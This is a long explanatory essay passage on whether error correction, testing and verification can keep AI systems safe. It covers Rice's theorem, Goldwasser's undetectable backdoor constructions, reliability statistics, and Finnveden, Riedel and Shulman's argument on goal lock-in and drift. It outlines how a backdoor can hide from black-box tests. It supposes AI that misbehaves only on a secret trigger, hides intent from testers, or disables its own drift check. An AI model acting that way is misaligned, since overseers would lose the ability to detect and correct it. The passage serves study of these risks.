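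A time limit also changes the problem, because anyone can find out whether a program orders a payment within its first 1,000 steps by running it for 1,000 steps. A language model with limits on the length of its prompts and answers also does a finite calculation, so in principle someone could check every prompt. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10^5,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Checking them all is infeasible in practice because of the amount of work, not because of Rice's theorem.

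Landry claims more than Rice's theorem proves. In the discussion of Petillo's essay, Landry says that no program can even approximately determine, "in relevant time intervals", whether an arbitrary program has some property, and that this applies to AI because nobody can predict what an AI will learn. But the theorem doesn't cover time limits or estimates, and testers can estimate how often a program fails by running it on a random sample of inputs. Landry's point about learning is more persuasive, because a proof about today's program may not apply after the program learns. Engineers could still allow only changes that a cautious checker approves, though they would lose some useful changes.

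Alfonseca and colleagues made a related argument in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge replied in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* that formal verification is still worthwhile, even though no procedure can check every arbitrary program. But CSER also warned that the consequences of running a complex program may be unpredictable in practice, and called this a great potential source of risk.

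*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves a limit on the probability that an agent of a particular design will break its safety rules, even if the agent has learned those rules imperfectly and plans imperfectly. It also proves that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent modified by attackers will ever break its safety rules, although the question is decidable for a fixed number of future steps. The two results are compatible because the limit doesn't apply to arbitrary agents.

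### Can an attacker hide a malfunction from every test?

Some malfunctions are undetectable for a different reason. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a company that pays a contractor to train a model, for example to approve or reject loan applications. The contractor adds a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's decision by slightly altering the application.

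One of their constructions uses digital signatures, a cryptographic way to confirm who sent a message. The contractor hides a signature in the least important digits of an application. If the signature is valid, the model gives the decision the contractor wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Someone who can only send applications to the model and read its decisions would have to forge a signature to find even one application that triggers the backdoor, so even billions of tests would not reveal it. The method works for any model, although an inspector who can read the model's code might notice the part that checks signatures.

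Another construction hides the backdoor even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose training starts from random numbers. The contractor replaces these with numbers that look random but contain the secret. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the inspector would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

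These results show that complete detection is impossible against a capable attacker, assuming the cryptography is sound. They don't show that accidental malfunctions are as hard to detect, since a bug or a faulty chip has no secret key. The construction that resists full inspection also isn't a result about large language models.

Goldwasser and other colleagues later showed, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), that it is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For example, suppose the right answer is always three times the input, with the numbers starting again from 0 after 100. A model gives the right answer for every input except 7, where the contractor has planted a false one.

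To get the answer for 7 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks about 47 and 40. The model correctly answers 40 (141 minus 101) and 19 (120 minus 101), and the difference, 21, is the right answer for 7. Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the chance that either one hits the trigger is at most about 2%. The user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common result. This works even if the user doesn't know that 7 is the trigger or that a trigger exists.

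The method works because the right answer for one input can be calculated from the right answers for others. Goldwasser and her colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of mathematical rule. Nobody knows how to do the same for a question such as when a tax return is due, because the deadline can't be calculated from the answers to random other questions. If the company has clean data, it can also remove the backdoor by training a new model itself, which is again easier than finding out what is wrong with the old one.

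### Does a corrector need as much variety as the world?

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby stated another limit, the law of requisite variety, in the 1950s. Suppose six disturbances could affect a system, and a controller has only two possible responses. Suppose also that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Each response can then bring at most one disturbance to the desired outcome, so two responses can deal with at most two of the six. More generally:

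number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

The controller in the example can't reduce the number of outcomes below three. To get the same outcome every time, it would need six responses.

Error-correcting memory can correct only as many different errors as its check bits can distinguish. If at most one bit flips in a seven-bit word, there are eight possible situations (no flip, or a flip in one of seven positions). The word's three check bits can form exactly eight patterns, so each situation has its own pattern, which identifies the right repair. Allowing two flips at once would add 21 more situations, and this code can't correct them because it has no patterns left.

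Restoring a checkpoint returns an AI's weights to the same saved values whatever happened to them, so this one response is enough for any number of disturbances. The law would seem to require as many responses as there are possible disturbances, but it assumes that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response, which a reset is designed to prevent. The law still applies to whatever the reset can't reach. For example, if an AI assistant has sent a hundred different wrong emails, each may need a different correction.

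Ashby and Roger Conant published a related theorem in 1970, in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system." In its usual reconstruction, the theorem shows only that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. This is weaker than the claim that a corrector has to model everything it corrects, which the title could suggest. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* criticizes the 1970 paper for making misleading claims and not clearly stating its result.

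A corrector may not need to identify the cause of an error. A car's cruise control adds power when the car is too slow and reduces it when the car is too fast, without distinguishing a hill from a headwind or a heavy trailer. Its designer only has to know roughly how much a change in power changes the speed, provided that the corrections are gentle and the disturbance is fairly steady. But cruise control needs a speedometer, and it is much less clear what could measure whether a general assistant is doing what its users want.

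### How much can testing prove?

Any limit on the total risk has to include malfunctions nobody has thought of:

total risk ≤ sum of the known risks + risk of everything else

Engineers can estimate known risks one at a time, but they need another way to limit unknown ones. They can restrict what the system can do, as with the £500 account, or test the whole system and count failures from any cause.

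Suppose a system fails with probability *p* each time someone uses it. The chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that *p* is below some limit, testers need enough trials that a system at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing them all. For small *p*, this gives:

n ≈ 3/p

To show that failures are rarer than one in a million trials, testers need about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4.7 million in total, and if two fail, about 6.3 million. Testers can calculate these numbers without listing the possible causes of failure.

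The trials do have to be representative of real use. Three million questions in English are weak evidence of how the assistant answers in Thai. They are even weaker evidence of how it responds to an attacker who knows the secret to a backdoor, because an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. Someone also has to judge whether each trial succeeded, which is easy when the failure is a payment to the wrong account but harder when it is slightly misleading advice.

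Testing requires an impractical number of trials when even one failure would be unacceptable. Suppose a service answers 100 million requests a day, and its developer wants the chance of a catastrophic failure in ten years to be below 1%. Fewer than one in about 36 trillion requests could fail this way. Testing for a failure rate that low would take about 110 trillion trials, as many requests as the service receives in 3,000 years.

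Butler and Finelli similarly concluded in 1993 that experiments can't establish the reliability needed in software that people's lives depend on, such as flight controls. A common requirement in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the formula above, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would still take 34 years. Fixing bugs found during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because the testers still have to show that the repaired program is reliable enough.

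Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what testers may reasonably believe after a period without failures. If they start with almost no opinion about the program's reliability, the chance that it will run for another period without failing is roughly:

chance of no failure = time already run / (time already run + further time)

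After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has about a 99% chance of running another ten hours without one, but only a 50% chance of running another 1,000. Its chance of running a million hours without failure is about 0.1%. Testers who want to claim more need other evidence, such as a proof or experience with very similar programs. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that testers can expect a million hours without failure after 1,000 hours of testing only if they expected almost as much before the tests began.

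For AI systems, such evidence goes out of date quickly. If a developer changes the weights, the instructions or the serving software, the earlier trials were of a different system. They still count if the developer can show that the change doesn't matter, but that is hard to do with a neural network, as the fine-tuning experiments with insecure code demonstrated. Developers can easily repeat automated tests, but they can't run 110 trillion of them after every update.

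Combining two weaker protections can reduce the testing needed, but only if they fail independently. Suppose the assistant orders a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 times, and a separate approval step misses a wrong payment less than once in 1,000 times. If these failures are independent, a wrong payment goes through less than once in a million times. Testers could check each part with about 3,000 trials, or 6,000 in total, while testing the combination directly would take 3 million. However, the failures may not be independent if both steps use similar models.

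## Can error correction keep a system that rewrites itself true to its purpose?

Tests of a model are weak evidence about how it behaves now if it has changed since. Today developers decide when to change a model, but future AI might change itself continually, by learning from its work and redesigning its own software and hardware. People disagree about whether error correction could stop such a system from drifting, which means gradually changing its behaviour or goals until it no longer does what its makers wanted.

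### Storing a goal for a million years

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in detail in *AGI and Lock-in* that an institution run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, not that it is likely or desirable. They assume that AGI exists, and define it as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

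Written rules preserve a goal badly, because they leave out most of what their writers thought. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by a new technology. An institution could instead store a whole AI mind that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders, and consult it whenever a new question came up.

A stored mind is a computer file, so the usual codes can protect it. Take a file of a trillion bits, each with one chance in a million of flipping in any year. In a single copy that nobody repairs, about 43% of the bits would be wrong after a million years. Keeping several copies, and setting every bit to the majority value once a year, changes the picture completely:

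| Copies | Wrong bits expected after a million years |
|---|---|
| 1, never repaired | About 430 billion |
| 3 | About 3 million |
| 5 | About 10 |
| 7 | About 0.00004 |

This assumes that the copies fail independently, but one fire could destroy every copy in a building. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore spread the copies over many distant places and replace any lost copy from the others. If each of ten sites independently has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 10^−20. The chance of this happening at least once in a million years is about 10^−14.

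Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then destroy the goal. Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation this century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do better, because asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI could run on nuclear power.

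### Why isn't a perfect copy enough?

Finnveden and colleagues point out the main limit of their argument. Digital error correction ensures that a computer stores data and executes programs correctly, but it doesn't prevent unpredictable changes that arise when the computer processes data correctly. The models that became misaligned after training on insecure code are an example, since their misalignment didn't require any calculation to go wrong.

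An AI that acts in the world has to keep learning about it. Human values seem to be spread over many habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and an AI's values might be too. In that case, any new experience could shift them. If the AI's goals were instead stored in a separate file that learning never changed, protecting the file would do much to protect the goals.

Even a separate file would have to state the goals using concepts, and the meaning of a concept can change. For example, the file might contain a rule that a person must approve every large payment. If the AI later came to count other AI agents as persons, it could follow the rule as written without any human approval, even though every bit of the file was still correct.

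Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about keeping goals stable than about storing them. They know of no credible argument that complete stability is impossible, but they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about an institution that stays on Earth and is willing to stop all progress, because it would have little left to learn.

### Resets, supervisors and repeated tests

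Resetting an AI to its original state erases whatever it has learned, including anything that changed its goals. But constant resets would make it incompetent at any task that requires experience. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest that the approach depend on the task. For a new or high-stakes question, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original AI and tell it only what it needs to know to judge the question. The institution would often return AI systems with routine jobs to a well-tested state.

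Some jobs, such as research, require long experience. Less experienced copies of an AI system would supervise its work on these jobs and would have to approve every new insight or design. The supervisors might not know whether each step was right, but they could block anything that looked catastrophic.

Another remedy is to have several AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question, then adopt the majority answer. This works against random drift, but much less well if all the systems read the same persuasive but mistaken argument.

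Finally, the institution would keep testing its AI systems in simulated situations, especially crises. Finnveden and colleagues argue that testers as capable as the AI would notice any clue that might reveal the test. But some situations are impossible to simulate. For example, an AI could decide to misbehave only after seeing the two prime factors of a certain enormous number. It could recognise them by multiplying them, but the testers would have no practical way to find them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI whenever it receives an unprecedented input like this, and examining its internal computations for signs that it plans to misbehave. They think an institution willing to make large sacrifices could probably develop AI transparent enough for this, though with significant uncertainty.

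It also matters which version does the checking. Suppose an AI is replaced by a new version every week, and each version checks only its successor. In a million years there would be about 52 million handovers. For a 99% chance that all of them preserve the goal, each handover's probability of failure could be at most one in five billion. Using a fresh copy of the original for every important judgement keeps errors from accumulating, because a mistake in one judgement doesn't alter the copy that makes the next. But the more the world changes, the more each copy has to learn before it can judge, and this learning could itself cause drift.

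The same methods could also preserve a terrible goal. Formation Research, which studies how to prevent undesirable lock-in, agrees that digital systems could preserve values indefinitely. It therefore proposes ways to disrupt such systems, such as adding random noise to an AI's weights or building in regular restarts. Finnveden and colleagues would use resets to keep a goal in place, whereas Formation Research hopes that a restart would interrupt an AI's control and give others a chance to end that control. A restart could do either, depending on what the saved copy values and who can act during the restart. Formation Research acknowledges that noise would probably make the AI generally less capable, and that some of its proposals wouldn't work against a superintelligence.

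### How could anyone tell that drift had happened?

An AI that stops paying a supplier after discovering a fraud has changed its behaviour, but it hasn't drifted from its purpose. Finnveden and colleagues propose three signs that a change is drift rather than a sensible response to new information.

One sign is a plain contradiction. If the original AI clearly stated that it must never pay without an invoice, and the current one plans to pay without one, any sensible listener would see that the two disagree.

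Another sign is that the original AI, given a short, accurate summary of what the current AI wants, is confident that this breaks a rule the original never wanted broken. Suppose the current AI has a long argument for bribing officials to speed up permits. The original doesn't need to follow the argument to object to the bribes. Finnveden and colleagues suggest having other AI systems search for accurate summaries that would make the original object.

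The remaining sign is that the AI's judgement depends on something it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it hears the arguments. To check this, the institution could give the same evidence to many fresh copies of the AI in different orders. The order is affecting their judgement if, for example, 60 out of 100 copies approve a plan when they hear about the savings first, but only 20 do when they hear about the legal risks first.

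These tests seem useful, but they can reject a sound change or miss a real drift. A doctor in 1800 who was told that surgeons would one day stop patients' hearts and cut them open might well have concluded that medicine had abandoned its purpose. The summary would have been accurate, but the doctor would have objected out of ignorance. And even if all the copies agree whatever the order of the arguments, they may all have drifted in the same direction.

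Some questions might keep producing these signs whatever the institution does. Finnveden and colleagues say that a sufficiently cautious institution could then choose a clearly safe option, even if it is not the best, and keep its AI systems away from the argument that caused the trouble. It could even halt progress in philosophy. This would keep the goal stable, but partly by preventing anyone from discovering that the goal was bad.

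### Is a little correction almost as good as an unlimited amount?

The essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* considers whether error correction could work on thoughts as well as on stored goals. People make mistakes at many levels, from misspelling words or leaving them out to writing whole programs on a false assumption or holding wrong political views for decades. Neural networks that generate images also make mistakes at many levels. A mistake near the level of pixels affects only a small spot, while a mistake at a higher level might put an eye in the middle of a limb. More advanced AI will presumably have more levels, so its mistakes might be even stranger.

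The essay argues that a modest amount of error correction is almost as good as an unlimited amount. It relies on threshold theorems, according to which a little extra redundancy makes errors too rare for anyone to observe once the error rate is low enough. The essay argues that an AI that designs itself could use this to make practically no errors whenever it chose to.

The paper acknowledges that "error" is a fuzzy idea for human-like thought, and that defining it in general would be as hard as formally specifying AI. But it argues that spotting a mistaken thought often takes far less work than coming up with it, and that correction is possible in all such cases. This argument is based on P ≠ NP, the claim that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but can't find one quickly. Most computer scientists believe this claim, but nobody has proved it.

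The answer is convincing for a mathematical proof or a sum, but less so for drift. P ≠ NP is about problems with a precise test for a correct solution, but there is no such test for whether an AI still has the right purpose. The part of the AI that recognises errors may be the part that has changed. If an assistant has come to value speed over honesty, it may treat an honest but slow answer as the error and correct it. The essay notes that people already have this problem, since some of their mistakes reinforce themselves and last for decades.

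The essay also argues that an AI shouldn't try to avoid every error. Very strict correction would eliminate interesting ideas before anyone could develop them, so the best error rate for creative thinking is close to the point where thoughts start to become noise. An AI could think loosely at first and then redo its important reasoning more rigorously. This would catch many bad conclusions, but if the AI's values had changed, the more rigorous reasoning would start from the changed values.

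Anders Sandberg's suggestion that AI may have a reliability threshold is also about mistakes in carrying out a task. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he adds that AI just past the threshold would need inefficient amounts of redundancy, and that later improvements would mainly make the system smaller. This is because more reliable copies need less redundancy. If copies decide by majority vote and their errors are independent, keeping the chance of a wrong majority below one in a billion takes 35 copies when each is wrong 10% of the time, 11 at 1%, and seven at 0.1%.

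Sandberg also distinguishes a reliable system from a predictable one. Children can't always predict what a good parent will do, but they can rely on the parent to try to help them. A system that learns should be reliable in this sense without always doing what it did before. This makes drift hard to measure, because comparing a system with an older version of itself measures only its predictability.

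### Does selection favour drift?

Ellen and Landry think that correction would eventually fail in AI that maintains itself. Besides their general arguments about layers and monitoring, they argue that such a system has no fixed reference to return to. As it learns, it adds new code, and its monitor has to change to interpret that code. Ellen argues that building in the right goals at the start doesn't help, because this ignores the variants the system adds later. A self-sufficient system would also have to replace worn-out hardware, perhaps with parts of a different design.

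Ellen and Landry also argue that the changes wouldn't be random, because variants of the code or hardware that happen to help such machinery survive and spread will become more common, whatever the designers intended. They call this substrate-needs convergence, where the substrate is the physical material the AI runs on. Machines can work at temperatures and pressures that would kill people, and Ellen argues that they need a wider range of conditions than people do. Over time, the machinery would therefore change the environment in ways that suit it, with lethal results for humans even if the AI didn't want to harm anyone.

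Ellen describes error correction as a narrower form of selection and asks whether it can counteract this broader kind. Suppose one component in a million is of a variant that spreads 1% faster per generation than the rest. Without correction, the variant will make up half of all components after about 1,400 generations. If a check removes just 2% of the variant in each generation, and none of the other components, the variant will become rarer instead. But if the check can't distinguish the variant from the other components, the variant will spread as if there were no check.

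Finnveden and colleagues give a reason to expect little selection of this kind. Diseases evolve because organisms make mistakes when they copy their genes, but digital error correction can nearly eliminate copying mistakes. Copies of an AI would still diverge as they had different experiences, but frequent resets would limit this, and supervisors could watch for bugs that seemed to spread themselves.

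This is a good answer for an institution that runs exact copies of the same software. It is weaker for an AI that redesigns itself, because such an AI creates new variants on purpose. The answer also depends on the institution having no serious competitors, which Finnveden and colleagues assume. If safety checks reduced one AI's growth from 10% to 9% a year, a rival that started at the same size and ran no checks would be about two and a half times as large after a century.

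### Error-correcting codes until the heat death of the universe

In the comments on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* (2023), Ellen debated these claims with Tamsin Leake, who thinks a sufficiently intelligent and well-aligned AI would notice the danger of selection and avoid it, if necessary by shutting down itself and every other AI. Leake expects one AI to gain control of the world, after which conditions on Earth would depend on its decisions and not on which machinery spreads fastest.

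Ellen replied that this assumes what the post disputes. To control its effects on the world, an AI has to keep detecting and correcting them, and the world is too complex for any AI to measure completely.

Leake answered that the first AI wouldn't need to interact with the world and could take a single action, probably designing a second AI. The second AI would "definitely keep itself aligned" and have enough error-correcting codes that its copies would be corrupted approximately zero times before the heat death of the universe, when no usable energy remains.

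Ellen accused Leake of attributing a "magical quality" to error-correcting codes by assuming that they work across all levels of a system. Ellen said Landry had already written a reply to a physicist who insisted that very good error correction would solve the whole problem.

The codes could probably do what Leake says for stored bits, as long as someone keeps replacing damaged copies. Ellen objects that an error checker would have to stay perfectly accurate for thousands of years, and would need another checker to check it. Von Neumann's work shows that checkers don't have to be perfect if faults are random and independent, because they can correct one another.

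But the codes don't guarantee that the second AI stays aligned. It would have to learn about the world to run it, so it could drift for the reasons Finnveden and colleagues give. Leake assumes that the first AI could find a design that doesn't drift.

Ellen told Leake that the burden of proof was on Leake. That is fair, given how much would depend on such an AI. But Ellen also claims in the post that no method can safely control self-sufficient learning machinery, which is at least as strong a claim and also needs a proof. Showing that codes can't guarantee alignment isn't enough, because alignment could still succeed without that guarantee.

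### A model that changes every week

A smaller example shows where each side is right. Suppose a company's invoice assistant learns from its work and gets new weights every Sunday. The company keeps a frozen copy of the January version. Every week, it asks the frozen copy and the current version the same 10,000 questions, using software that gives identical answers when the weights are identical.

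Comparing the new model with the frozen copy is a good way to catch sudden damage. If a training bug makes the new model add up columns wrongly, hundreds of answers will differ. The comparison can also catch slow drift. Suppose 0.5% of the answers change every week and never change back, and the company investigates whenever more than 2% differ. Comparing with the January copy would raise an alarm in the fifth week. Comparing each model with the previous week's would never raise one, even though 26% of the answers would have changed after a year.

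However, comparing the new model with the frozen copy also flags changes that the company wants. If the government moves a tax deadline in March, the new model will give the new date and the January copy will give the old one. More correct answers will differ in this way as the year goes on. The company could raise the 2% limit, but then it would miss more real drift. It could also replace the January copy with a newer one, but that would accept any drift that had already happened.

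The approach of Finnveden and colleagues suggests showing the January copy the new tax law and asking again, as a better test. If its answer now matches the new model's, the law explains the difference, and the company can concentrate on the answers that still differ. But this works only if the documents are genuine. A forged letter with new bank details for a supplier could lead both versions to pay a thief.

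| What happens | Does comparison with the January copy help? |
|---|---|
| A training bug makes the new model add wrongly | Yes, many answers differ |
| The model slowly becomes less careful | Yes, once enough answers have changed |
| The government changes a tax deadline | No, it rejects the correct new date until someone shows it the law |
| Both versions believe a false date | No, the answers match |
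| The new model misbehaves only after a rare phrase | No, unless a question contains the phrase |
| Correct payments add up to a harmful effect | No, both versions would make the same payments |

The last row is closest to what worries Ellen and Landry. Suppose the assistant pays automated invoices at once and sends handwritten ones to an employee, which takes a week. Both versions do this, and every payment is correct. But if thousands of companies use similar assistants, suppliers that don't automate their invoices may gradually lose business to those that do. The economy would become better suited to machines even though no AI had drifted from its January version. Someone would have to look at the suppliers rather than the model to detect this.

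The example also shows that a learning system can have a fixed reference. Error-correcting codes could keep the January copy exact for as long as the company exists. But the world in which the company applies it changes, so the copy becomes a worse standard even though none of its bits has changed.

How much these gaps matter depends on whether the company can undo the drift and how long the system has to last. Suppose the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each week of drifting in a harmful way, and each weekly check then has a 50% chance of catching the drift. The model would be in a harmful state about 0.2% of the time, which the company might accept if it can repair the damage. But suppose one such drift in a thousand leads the model to disable the check for good. That has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each week, or about 0.05% over ten years. Over a million years, at the same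 weekly rate, it would be practically certain.
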